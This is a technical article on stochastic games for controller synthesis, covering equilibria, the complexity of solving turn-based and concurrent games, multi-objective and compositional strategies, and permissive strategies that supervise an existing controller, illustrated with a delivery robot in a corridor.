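⟨⟨robot:person⟩⟩ max=? (P [F robot_past] + P [F person_past])

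gives the highest sum of the two probabilities in a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. The equilibrium must be subgame-perfect, meaning that this holds from every state of the game. An equilibrium with the highest sum is optimal for social welfare. For costs such as time or energy, a "min" version of the formula looks for the lowest sum.

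The passing game has three equilibria. In the first, the robot takes north and the person takes south. In the second, they swap sides. In the third, each tosses a fair coin to choose a side. The first two have a sum of 2, since both get past with certainty, and the third has a sum of 1.5.

The players' goals can change the outcome. In an example from the 2020 paper, two users share a radio channel, and each has enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit at once, each succeeds with probability q. If each user wants its message to get through at some point, in the best equilibrium one waits while the other transmits, and both succeed with probability 1. If each wants to be among the first to transmit, both transmit immediately and each succeeds with only probability q.

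These computations need stronger assumptions than worst-case computations do. Each player's outcome must eventually be settled with probability 1, whatever the players do, or the estimates may oscillate. Even estimates that converge don't always rise steadily towards the answer, so an intermediate result isn't necessarily a lower bound. The solver again stops when successive estimates are close, without giving an error bound.

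### Why an equilibrium guarantees less than a value

In the best equilibria of the passing game, the robot gets past with probability 1. But a robot that takes the north side to follow one of these equilibria has a guaranteed probability of only 0.5, which is less than the 0.75 it could secure by tossing a coin. Even a person who isn't hostile may hold the robot to 0.5 by following the other equilibrium, in which the person takes the north side.

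When the players' goals are directly opposed, an opponent who departs from an equilibrium can't reduce the controller's result, because anything that hurt the controller would help the opponent, and the opponent can't gain by departing from an equilibrium. If the goals aren't directly opposed, a departure can hurt both players, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only changes that benefit the player who makes them. In these games, it therefore doesn't protect the controller against an opponent's mistakes, ignorance or choice of a different equilibrium.

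A shared signal can solve the problem of choosing between equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring their recommendation if the others follow theirs. For two walkers meeting in a corridor, a light that assigns each a side would be enough if both can see it.

*Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) added correlated equilibria to PRISM-games, along with a social fairness criterion that minimizes the difference between the players' results. In its example, three cars meet at an intersection, and car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3. A car that proceeds safely gets 5 and one that yields gets −5, but if all three yield, each gets −10. In a crash, the car with the right of way gets −100 and the one that should have yielded gets −1000.

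| Equilibrium | What happens | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest welfare, Nash or correlated | car 2 yields, the others proceed | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Fairest Nash | car 1 always yields and the others usually do | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 |
| Fairest correlated | a fair signal lets either car 2 or the other two proceed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a signal, all three cars do badly in the fairest equilibrium. The signal works like a traffic light and greatly reduces the welfare lost to fairness. Total welfare is then 5 below the welfare optimum.

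Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute. For a single round of play, a linear program finds the one with the highest welfare, while Nash equilibria with more than two players require nonlinear optimization over many combinations of actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that, on one family of games with three players and four actions each, computing the best Nash equilibrium took 598.5 seconds and the best correlated one took 0.08 seconds. With eight players and three actions each, the correlated equilibrium took 22.8 seconds and the Nash computation didn't finish in 30 minutes.

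Both kinds of equilibrium depend on the modeller knowing what the other players want. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also consider a reckless driver in car 2, whose loss in a three-car crash is only 4.5. This driver would rather crash than yield, so the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare is now for car 2 to proceed and the others to yield. If the designers of car 1 assumed an ordinary driver, their car also proceeds and gets −1000. If car 1 always yields, it gets at least −10 whatever the other two do.

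## How hard are these games to solve in theory?

Value iteration and strategy iteration solve most published models quickly, but each needs exponentially many rounds on some games. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every input in polynomial time, meaning that the running time stays below a fixed power of the input's length, such as n³. Whether turn-based games are tractable was an open problem from 1992 until November 2026. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. In such a game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player sees every earlier move, as in a turn-based game. Papers written weeks before, such as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), still describe the problem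 as open.

### One player, or one round

An MDP can be written as a linear program. For the robot that always enters the corridor, only the person has choices, and the program is to maximize v0 + v1 subject to

v0 ≤ v1, v1 ≤ 0.95 and v1 ≤ 0.6 + 0.3v0

The solution is v0 = v1 = 6/7, the same worst case as before. A matrix game, which lasts one round, can also be written as a linear program. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, so MDPs and matrix games have been tractable for decades.

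Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations in Khachiyan's result grows with the number of digits in the data. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this. OpenAI released one for linear programming on November 24, 2026, so MDPs and matrix games now have strongly polynomial algorithms too. The limit on the number of operations is the same whether an engineer writes a probability as 0.3 or to fifty decimal places, although each operation takes longer on longer numbers. Before this, theorists had strongly polynomial methods for MDPs only in special cases, such as a fixed discount factor.

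In the linear program above, every inequality limits a value from above, so maximizing pushes all the values up to their correct levels. This no longer works with a second player. Once the robot can choose as well, its inequalities limit v0 from below (v0 ≥ 0.9 and v0 ≥ v1), while the person's inequalities limit v1 from above, so the program has to push v0 down and v1 up. Minimizing v0 − v1 gives the correct values, 0.9 and 0.87. Minimizing v0 − 10v1, with both values capped at 1, gives 1 and 0.9, because a higher v0 relaxes the limit on v1. The engineer can't tell from the inequalities which objective to use.

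### Turn-based games from 1992 to 2026

Condon proved in 1992 that the problem of deciding whether the value is above a given threshold is in both NP and coNP. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Here the proofs are lookup tables. The table "take the detour" proves that the robot can guarantee 0.9, because fixing it leaves an MDP, which is easy to solve. The table "always block" proves that the robot can't guarantee 0.95. A problem in both classes can't be among the hardest in NP unless NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists doubt. Condon's result doesn't give a fast way to find the right table, and a controller with two actions in each of 30 states has about a billion tables.

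Walter Ludwig published a much faster randomised algorithm in 1995, whose expected running time is roughly 2^√n for n states. Algorithms of this kind remove one action at random, solve the smaller game, and check whether the removed action would improve the result. If it would, they switch to it and continue. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) gives a better bound for one of these algorithms.

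Some special cases were already easy. Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for turn-based games with a fixed discount factor. If only r of a game's n positions are coin tosses, an algorithm that combines value iteration with a backward search takes on the order of r × 2^r × (r log r + n) steps. With a million positions, ten of them coin tosses, that is about ten billion steps.

Progress on the general case was fast in 2026. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) credits Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for these games. In October, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) lowered the time to quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of log n. OpenAI reached quasipolynomial time independently. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a web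 page covering part of the set of manuscripts OpenAI released on October 6, lists a family of quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. The polynomial-time algorithm that Kalai reports followed in November.

The table shows how these bounds grow. Each entry is the exponent e in a running time of 2^e, with hidden constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2. The real constants are different, so only the growth is meaningful.

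| Method | Growth | e for 1,024 states | e for 1,048,576 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every lookup table | 2^n | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Ludwig (randomised) | 2^√n | 32 | 1,024 |
| Feodorov and Haslebacher | 2^(√n log² n) | 3,200 | 409,600 |
| Soleymani and Farina | 2^(log³ n) | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| A polynomial algorithm, for example | n³ | 30 | 60 |

On these assumptions, the quasipolynomial bound is smaller than Ludwig's only above about a billion states, and both are too large to be useful at a million. Existing solvers finish some large games in seconds because those games are far from the worst case. The new bounds limit worst-case running time but don't yet give engineers a faster solver.

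### How the quasipolynomial algorithm works

The equations for the values define a function that takes one estimate per state and returns updated estimates. The values are a fixed point of this function, so the update leaves them unchanged. When any two sets of estimates are both updated, the largest difference between them across all states never increases. If every update multiplies this difference by at most 1 − γ, the function is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point.

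The corridor equations aren't a contraction, because a change in v1 can pass to v0 at full size. Multiplying every update by 1 − γ, for a small positive γ, makes them a contraction. In the game, this adds a chance γ of failure to every move. γ may have to be exponentially small to avoid disturbing the answer, and value iteration needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/γ.

Suppose a process succeeds in each second with probability 10⁻⁷, fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, and otherwise continues. Its value is 1/3, and value iteration from 0 needs about 42 million rounds to come within 10⁻⁶ of it. Bisection is much faster here because there is only one unknown, the solution of x = 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 3 × 10⁻⁷)x. At x = 0.5 the right side is slightly less than 0.5, so the value must be below 0.5. Nineteen such tests give the same precision.

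With many unknowns, the update for one state depends on the estimates for the others, so a single test no longer shows whether a value lies above or below the guess. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm keeps a range of the same width for each of the d unknown values. Each round cuts an eighth of the width from the top or bottom of every range without excluding any true value. After 104 rounds, the width has fallen from 1 to less than 10⁻⁶, however small γ is.

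To cut safely, the algorithm needs a label for each range. The label must be "high" if the value lies in the top eighth, which lets the algorithm cut the bottom eighth, and "low" if the value lies in the bottom eighth, which lets it cut the top eighth. Either label is safe for values in between. In the corridor game, both ranges start as 0 to 1. The value 0.9 is in the top eighth, so its label must be "high" and its range becomes 0.125 to 1. The value 0.87 is just below the top eighth, so its range can become either 0.125 to 1 or 0 to 0.875.

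The algorithm finds these labels by solving smaller problems. It picks two groups of unknowns, each with at most half of the total. For each group, it fixes all the other unknowns at the midpoints of their ranges and solves for the group. In a game, this is like replacing the other states with final states that have fixed values. It then combines the two solutions. If the combined estimates are almost a fixed point, they solve the whole problem. Otherwise they provide labels, but these are reliable only for values extremely close to an end of their range, within a distance proportional to γ.

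Boosting makes the labels reliable over the whole eighth. The technique comes from machine learning, where AdaBoost combines many barely useful rules into an accurate one. Here the algorithm collects several of the weak labellings and takes a majority vote for each end of each range.

The half-size problems need labels too, so the algorithm keeps splitting them until one unknown is left, which it can find by bisection. There are about log₂ d levels, and the number of calls multiplies at each level. For an error of ε, the total time is at most (log(1/(γε)))^(C log² d), where C is a constant. An exponentially small γ has little effect on this bound because it appears only inside a logarithm.

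Chen, Li and Yannakakis had already shown that about d log(1/ε) evaluations of the function are enough, but their method took exponential time to choose where to evaluate it. Soleymani and Farina shortened that computation. Their algorithm works for any function that never increases the largest difference, whether or not it comes from a game.

The OpenAI algorithms also use monotonicity, which means that raising one state's estimate never lowers another's. Soleymani and Farina cite a proof that any algorithm that can only evaluate a monotone function needs more than polynomially many evaluations in some cases. A polynomial algorithm therefore has to use something besides monotonicity, such as the contraction or the structure of the game.

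### One problem in several forms

All these results apply to more than reachability. In a discounted game with a factor of 0.9, a reward t steps ahead counts 0.9^t times as much as one now. To turn this into a reachability game, scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let play end at each step with probability 0.1. When it ends, the controller wins with a probability equal to the current reward. Play is still going after t steps with probability 0.9^t, so the probability of winning is

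0.1 × (r₀ + 0.9r₁ + 0.9²r₂ + …)

A mean-payoff game, in which the players compete over the long-run average reward, becomes a discounted game if the discount factor is close enough to 1. For example, if the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the long-run average is 0.5. The discounted total, scaled by one minus the factor, is 0.526 for a factor of 0.9 and 0.5025 for a factor of 0.99. A reachability game becomes a mean-payoff game if each step spent in the target earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. A run that reaches the target and stays there then has an average of 1.

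Andersson and Miltersen proved that turn-based stochastic games with discounted, mean-payoff, parity and reachability objectives are all polynomial-time equivalent. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of these objectives would therefore give one for all of them, including the parity games used to check rPATL* properties. The conversions can still be impractical because the new game may contain probabilities of 10⁻⁶⁰, as Berthon and colleagues' reduction showed.

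Games without chance are easier in some respects. Zwick and Paterson, in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, gave an algorithm that is fast when the rewards are small whole numbers, and they reduced these games to Condon's. With chance, small numbers don't help. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, showed that stochastic mean-payoff games are equally hard whether the input numbers are in binary or in unary, where writing 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols. The probability that a fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row is about one in a billion, so a game can produce extreme numbers even if none appear in its description.

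Researchers have also tried to explain why solvers do so well in practice. Smoothed analysis adds a small amount of random noise to the worst-case input and measures the typical running time. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, 2026) and Loff and Skomra (*Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, 2026) independently proved polynomial bounds on this running time for games without chance on any graph. Small random changes to the numbers in a hard instance of these games therefore usually remove the difficulty. These results suggest why solvers also do well on stochastic games, but they don't prove it.

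An optimal strategy can be harder to find than a value. In a reachability game, once the exact values are known, a backward search from the targets quickly finds an optimal strategy. For mean-payoff games, *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that knowing the values doesn't make optimal strategies any easier to find.

*Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2024) shows how to rewrite Condon's games as a question about semidefinite programs, which generalize linear programs. At the time, this suggested that the semidefinite question was hard, since a fast method for it would also have solved Condon's games, a famous open problem. The games have had a polynomial-time algorithm since November, so the reduction is no longer evidence that the semidefinite question is hard.

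### Concurrent games

If all the probabilities in a turn-based game are fractions, so are its values. This isn't true of concurrent games. In the passing game, suppose that two walkers who both take the north side pass with probability 0.5, collide with probability 0.3, and otherwise step back and try again. If both take the south side, they pass or collide with equal probability. The value v is then the value of this matrix game:

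| | Person takes north | Person takes south |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes north | 0.5 + 0.2v | 1 |
| Robot takes south | 1 | 0.5 |

This leads to the equation 0.2v² − 1.1v + 0.75 = 0, and the solution is v = (11 − √61)/4, or about 0.797.

If a larger game starts by picking one of several such games at random, its value is the average of theirs. Checking that value against a threshold then means comparing a sum of square roots with a given number. Such sums can be very close together, as with √10 + √11 ≈ 6.4789 and √5 + √18 ≈ 6.4787, and with more terms the differences can be much smaller. This comparison problem is known as SQRT-SUM, and Asadi and Chatterjee describe whether it is even in NP as a long-standing open problem. Earlier work showed that exact threshold questions about concurrent games are at least as hard as SQRT-SUM.

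Asadi and Chatterjee prove that solving these games is also at least as hard as PosSLP, which asks whether a given sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number. Even a short sequence can produce an enormous number. For example, squaring 2 thirty times in a row gives a number with about 323 million digits. As an upper bound, they prove that checking either a "yes" or a "no" answer reduces to deciding whether some system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

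An engineer can avoid the exact question by allowing a margin. With a threshold of 0.9 and a margin of 10⁻⁶, the solver only has to distinguish values of at least 0.900001 from values of at most 0.899999, and either answer is acceptable for values in between. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that this version is in both NP and coNP, so both yes and no answers have short proofs, as they do for turn-based games. A 2004 paper had claimed this for reachability, but others found an error in its proof in 2008.

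The proofs can't be strategies written out in full, because near-optimal strategies may need doubly exponentially small probabilities, such as 2 to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 20, this number has more than 315,000 zeros after the decimal point, while the smallest positive number in ordinary floating-point arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Later work stored the strategies compactly, in a form like scientific notation, but checking them still required the ability to solve NP problems. Asadi and Chatterjee removed that requirement. Their result limits how hard approximation can be but doesn't give a fast way to do it. The best lower bound is that approximation is at least as hard as solving turn-based games, but we can now conclude very little from this.

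Discounting makes concurrent games easier. If the discount factor is fixed, value iteration takes polynomial time, with one linear program per state in each round. For rewards between 0 and 1, scaled as above, an error of 10⁻⁶ takes about 1,400 rounds with a factor of 0.99 and about 14 million with a factor of 0.999999. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm approximates the values in quasipolynomial time even when the factor is exponentially close to 1. This doesn't give a quasipolynomial bound for reachability without discounting, because the known way to approximate those values uses factors doubly exponentially close to 1. The algorithm's time bound is then exponential, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − discount factor), which is exponential for such factors.

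### Counting states

All these bounds relate the running time to the number of states, which can be far larger than the program that describes the model. Each yes/no variable in the program can double the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. A model with 30 such variables can have about a billion states, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes 8.6 gigabytes. With 40 variables, this rises to 8.8 terabytes. So even an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states can take time exponential in the length of the program.

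Requirements can also make the model much larger. A deadline of 1,000,000 steps takes only seven digits to write, but a solver that adds the remaining steps to the state can multiply the size of the model by a million. Some extensions make the problem itself harder in theory, such as several objectives at once or hidden states. Hidden states can make a question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it for every model.

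## How can a controller meet several requirements at once, and how can a large system be split?

Suppose the delivery robot uses one unit of energy per minute, so the detour takes six units and each trip into the corridor takes two. The detour guarantees a delivery probability of 0.9. Always using the corridor guarantees an average energy use of at most 2/0.7, or about 2.86 units. No strategy guarantees both, but separate rPATL formulas for the two requirements would both be true, since each may rely on a different strategy.

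A multi-objective formula puts all the requirements under one coalition operator, so a single strategy has to meet them all:

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ (P≥0.88 [F goal] ∧ R≤5 [F end])

A pair of figures is achievable if one robot strategy guarantees both against every strategy of the person. In the corridor game, the strategies without randomness give these pairs:

| Robot's strategy | Delivery probability | Average energy |
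|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.9 | 6 |
| Corridor once, then detour | 0.87 | 3.8 |
| Corridor up to twice, then detour | 0.861 | 3.14 |
| Always corridor | 0.857 | 2.86 |

The corridor is sufficient if the required delivery probability is 0.85, but no row of the table achieves at least 0.88 with at most five units. A robot can meet both requirements by choosing randomly at the start, taking the detour with probability 8/15 and otherwise using the corridor throughout. It then delivers with probability at least 0.88 and uses at most 4.53 units on average. The five-unit limit holds only on average, since every run that takes the detour still uses six units.

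The four pairs lie on a straight line, and mixing strategies gives all the points between them. This line is the Pareto frontier, the set of pairs in which neither value can improve without worsening the other. Each extra percentage point of delivery probability requires 0.73 more units of energy. Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, define the frontier as a limit. A point belongs to it if the controller can meet every slightly weaker demand but no slightly stronger one, so the point itself may not be achievable.

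### Value iteration with sets

Ordinary value iteration keeps one number per state. Chen and colleagues keep a set of achievable vectors, with one coordinate per objective. Costs count as negative rewards, so that more is always better. Each round updates the sets as follows:

1. At a controller state, combine the sets of all the actions and add every mixture of their vectors, because the controller can choose at random.
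2. At an environment state, keep only the vectors that belong to the set of every action, because the controller must be ready for each of them.
3. At a chance state, average the sets of the next states, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Add the state's own rewards, then add every vector that is worse in all coordinates, because a strategy that guarantees more also guarantees less.

A third action for the person, walking slowly ahead of the robot, shows why the environment's step matters. When the person does this, the robot gets through with probability 0.95 but uses three extra units of energy. Blocking is now the worst action for delivery, and walking slowly is the worst for energy. The table lists the corners of each set as (probability, energy).

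| Round | At s0 | At s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.9, 6) and (0, 2) | (0.6, 3) |
| 2 | (0.9, 6) and (0.6, 5) | (0.87, 3) |
| 3 | (0.9, 6) and (0.87, 5) | (0.87, 3) |

In round 2, blocking followed by the detour gives 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87 for 1.8 units, and walking slowly gives 0.95 for 3 units. The best pair the robot can guarantee before it knows what the person will do is (0.87, 3), although no single action leads to that pair. Further rounds don't change the result. Guaranteeing 0.88 now takes 5⅓ units, so the robot cannot meet the limit of 5.

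In most games the sets keep changing slightly. For stopping games, in which play ends with probability 1 whatever the players do, Chen and colleagues calculate how many rounds are enough for any chosen precision. The number can be exponential in the number of states.

Storing and combining the sets also becomes slow and memory-intensive. Parker identifies the averaging step as the bottleneck, because averaging two sets with 100 corners each can produce 10,000 corners, while a union or an intersection produces a few hundred. PRISM-games took 2,603 seconds on a driving model with three objectives and only 501 states.

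### Strategies that remember what they promised

The corners of the sets also serve as the controller's memory. Kwiatkowska describes a construction in which each memory mode is a vector that the controller is currently aiming for. For the guarantee (0.88, 5⅓), the robot first chooses the aim (0.9, 6), which means taking the detour, with probability 1/3, or (0.87, 5), which means entering the corridor, with probability 2/3. If the person blocks and the robot returns to s0, it needs a delivery probability of 0.9 from there to meet the guarantee, so it switches to the aim (0.9, 6). A robot without memory, which would use the same probabilities on every visit to s0, would need 5.44 units instead of 5⅓ for the same delivery probability.

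Some games need far more memory than this. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the controller must reach each of three final targets with probability at least 1/3, which means exactly 1/3. At each stage, there is a 1/2 chance that the controller must end the game, either by picking that stage's target or by letting a lottery choose between the other two. Otherwise, the environment can let play continue or end it with a check, which sends play to that stage's target with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the controller choose between the other two. To meet all three requirements wherever the environment might call a check, the controller must pick the stage's target directly with probability 1/3 at stage 1, 2/3 at stages 2 and 3, 5/6 at stages 4 and 5, and so on, approaching 1. A controller with finitely many modes and a fixed rule for switching between them can use only finitely many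 probabilities, so it must eventually use a wrong one, and the environment can call a check at that stage.

Two modes are enough if the controller changes mode at random. It uses the lottery in the "open" mode and picks the target directly in the "closed" mode. It starts in the open mode with probability 2/3, and after each odd-numbered stage an open controller closes with probability 1/2. The probability of being open is then 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and so on, which matches the required probability of using the lottery. Suitable choices in the two modes also give the right probabilities at the checks.

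*Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2013) meets several requirements at once with controllers that update their memory at random, because deterministic winning strategies can need infinite memory. In stopping games, a controller that switches randomly between finitely many modes can come arbitrarily close to the Pareto frontier.

Forbidding randomness makes the problem much harder. Chen and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can decide in general whether a deterministic winning strategy exists, even for stopping games. They encode a counter with value c as the probability (2/3) × 2⁻ᶜ, which halves whenever the counter goes up by one. With this encoding, a requirement to meet several probability bounds can force the controller to simulate an arbitrary computer program.

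### When neither side can force its aim

With one objective, if no controller can guarantee it, then some environment strategy defeats every controller. With several objectives, there may be no such strategy, as a small game in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) shows. In a robot version of that game, the robot either stays at its dock or enters a corridor, where a person sends it to the north exit or the south exit. The robot must either leave by the north exit with probability 1, or have a positive probability of staying at the dock and a positive probability of leaving by the south exit.

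Neither the robot nor the person has a winning strategy, because whichever one commits to a strategy first can be beaten by the other. If the robot always enters, it fails when the person sometimes sends it south. If it sometimes stays and sometimes enters, it fails when the person always sends it north. Likewise, a person who always sends the robot north loses to a robot that always enters, and a person who sometimes sends it south loses to a robot that sometimes stays and sometimes enters.

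Graf and colleagues show where this can happen for qualitative requirements, under which an event must have either probability 1 or a positive probability. If the requirements are joined only by "and", or only by "or", one side always has a winning strategy. The same is true of any combination of "and" and "or" if all the requirements are probability-1 requirements, or all are positive-probability requirements. Deciding who wins in these cases is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough, but the known algorithms take exponential time.

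A controller can easily meet several positive-probability requirements by choosing at random, at the start, among strategies that each meet one of them. Each requirement is then met with positive probability. Requirements with probability 1 are harder to combine because the controller must remember which targets it has already visited. With ten targets, there are 1,024 possible sets to remember.

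If a formula contains both "and" and "or" and mixes both types, there may be no winner, and the problem becomes NEXPTIME-hard, so even an algorithm that can guess solutions takes exponential time on some inputs. When the formula contains no requirement to stay in a safe set with positive probability, a winning controller only needs to remember which states it has visited, so an algorithm can solve the problem. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists for formulas with such requirements.

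For bounds on probabilities and rewards, the same question was still open when Graf and colleagues wrote, except in the case of two objectives. For that case, *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (2016) shows that the achievable sets of stopping games have finitely many corners, which leads to an exact decision procedure.

Requirements joined only by "or" are simpler. Once the controller's strategy is fixed, the environment can mix its replies, so the outcomes it can force form a convex set. If the controller always meets at least one bound, this set never enters the region where all the bounds fail, and a straight line separates the two. The controller therefore only has to maximize one weighted sum of the rewards, and a lookup table is enough for that. Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable table exists is NP-complete. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions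 of Multiple Objectives* (Winkler and Weininger, 2021) adds further complexity bounds for reachability and safety, and an iterative algorithm that approximates the frontier.

### Rules that must hold on every run

An engineer may want a controller that meets one requirement on every run, even those of probability 0, and achieves the best possible average result subject to that requirement. Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, study such controllers with finite memory and no randomness.

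Suppose a robot knocks at a door, and each knock has probability 1/2 of getting an answer. With no other requirement, the robot can knock until someone answers and succeed with probability 1. Suppose a second requirement, which must hold on every possible run, forbids it to knock forever. Endless silence has probability 0 but is still a possible run, so the robot must give up after some number of knocks N, and it succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. Ten knocks give about 0.999, but no permitted controller reaches the value of 1.

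An engineer can therefore ask three questions. Yamauchi and Tei show that these differ in difficulty for conditions of the form "if this happens infinitely often, so does that". Deciding whether a controller can meet a given target, such as 0.99, is coNP-complete. Deciding whether any controller attains the best value is harder under standard assumptions, because it can require a series of NP questions, each depending on earlier answers. Computing the exact value is hard in the same way. In practice, a target slightly below the value is best, as with hide-or-run.

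### Long-run averages and ratios

For a system that runs indefinitely, energy per hour matters more than total energy, and a vehicle's fuel efficiency is a ratio of two totals. The sets described above are based on rewards summed over a finite number of steps, and those steps have no effect on a long-run average.

*Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Long-Run Objectives*, by Basset, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, reduces a requirement on a long-run average to a requirement on a running total. To guarantee an average reward of at least v, it is enough to subtract v from the reward at every step and keep the expected running total from ever falling below some fixed level. *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* (Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche, 2016) explains how the method also works for ratios. The ratio of r to c is at least v when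 the long-run average of r − v × c is at least 0.

The algorithm again iterates over sets, which now contain the debts that are enough to start with, up to a maximum M for each objective. If the set at the starting state becomes empty, M was too small, so the algorithm squares M and restarts. A separate test first checks that the target is achievable, because the search would never end if it were not. The resulting controller has finite memory and misses the target by at most a chosen error.

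A controller with finite memory cannot always avoid this error. Suppose a robot has to spend half its time at each of two stations, and each trip between them takes a minute. If it always stays 1,000 minutes at each station, it spends 1,000/2,002 of its time at each, or about 0.4995. To reach one half at both, the robot has to keep lengthening its stays, which takes infinite memory.

The robot could also toss a coin to choose one station and stay there forever. It would then spend half its time at each station in expectation, but every run would neglect one station completely. Basset and colleagues therefore distinguish averages that hold in expectation from averages that hold with probability 1. Their algorithm handles several probability-1 averages in any turn-based game. For expected averages, they require that the controller can always reach, with probability 1, any part of the game where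 play could settle. It can then move between these parts in suitable proportions.

### Solving a system one component at a time

A system of ten components with 1,000 states each can have 10³⁰ states, and computing a set of vectors for each state adds to the work. Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche (2014), in *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, proposed solving each component as a separate game and combining the strategies.

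Components carry out shared actions together and all other actions on their own. The controller of the whole system makes all the choices that the individual controllers made. The environment player makes the remaining choices and also decides which component moves next. When solving one component, the method treats all the others as part of that component's environment.

That would be too pessimistic if a component could assume nothing about its neighbours, so the method uses contracts. In the basic assume-guarantee rule,

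- component 1's controller guarantees A,
- component 2's controller guarantees "if A, then B",
- so the two controllers together guarantee B.

Component 2's controller can't satisfy its contract by causing A to fail, because component 1 guarantees A whatever component 2 and the rest of its surroundings do. The contract "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", so the method needs strategies for combinations of objectives, not just single ones.

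The combined guarantee depends on several conditions. Whenever a component's controller can choose a shared action, the other components that share it must be ready to take it, and the environment must have no choice in how they do so. The properties must depend only on the sequence of actions. Ratios such as energy per delivery qualify, but averages per step don't, because steps taken by other components would change them. For rules with contracts, the environment must also be fair, meaning that it lets every component move infinitely often with probability 1. If the combined system is bound to get stuck, no fair environment exists and the guarantee holds vacuously, so the engineer has to rule this out separately.

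Basset and colleagues illustrate the method with two small games that share the actions a and b. Component 1 also has a private action d. The system has two requirements, measured in the long run:

- b and d together must occur at least 9/8 times per shared action.
- b must make up at most 3/4 of the shared actions.

The contract limits x, the proportion of shared actions that are a. Component 1's controller takes d at every opportunity. If y is the number of b and d actions per shared action, this strategy guarantees x + (2/3)y ≥ 1, so y is at least 9/8 when x is at most 1/4. Component 2's controller keeps the proportion of a to at most 1/4 and that of b to at most 3/4. Together, the two controllers meet both requirements. If the assumed limit on x were 0.4, component 1's controller could guarantee only y ≥ 0.9.

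The engineer doesn't have to guess the limit of 1/4, because the software computes a Pareto set for each component and keeps the combinations in which both components have the same limit for a. Every target in the resulting set is achievable, but the set can miss some that a controller of the whole system could achieve, because each local strategy uses only the history of its own component. A target missing from the set may therefore still be achievable.

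At run time, the combined controller stores the local strategies separately and updates a strategy only when its component takes part in an action. Parker reports that an aircraft power network was split into two components of 24,744 states each, which took 3,325 and 2,377 seconds to solve with three objectives per component. The undivided system could have up to 612 million states. A temperature-control system with three components of 1,478 to 1,740 states took 1,632 seconds in total, and its undivided model could have up to 3.8 billion states. Parker reports no times for the undivided systems, so these figures don't measure how much time splitting saves.

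## How can a solved game supervise another controller at run time?

The methods described so far produce a single strategy, which fixes what the controller does. Many systems already have a controller, such as a neural network trained by trial and error or a person with a joystick, and it may pursue aims that the game leaves out, such as a smooth ride. A solved game can protect such a system by ruling out some actions and letting the existing controller choose among the rest. Having several allowed actions also helps when conditions change after deployment. If the lookup table lists only the detour and builders close it, the robot has no instructions, whereas a table of all acceptable actions may still contain a usable one.

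### Strategies that allow several actions

Dräger, Forejt and colleagues compute such tables for turn-based games in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015). A permissive strategy, which they call a multi-strategy, allows one or more actions in each controller state. It is sound if every strategy that keeps to the allowed actions meets the requirement, whatever the environment does.

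To check soundness, the solver deletes the blocked actions and lets the environment player make all the remaining choices, including the controller's, which gives an MDP with one hostile player. If the robot in the corridor game may take either the detour or the corridor, the hostile player always enters the corridor and blocks it, so the worst-case delivery probability is 0.857. If the engineer requires at least 96% of the best possible delivery probability, which is 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864, allowing both actions isn't sound, and only the detour remains.

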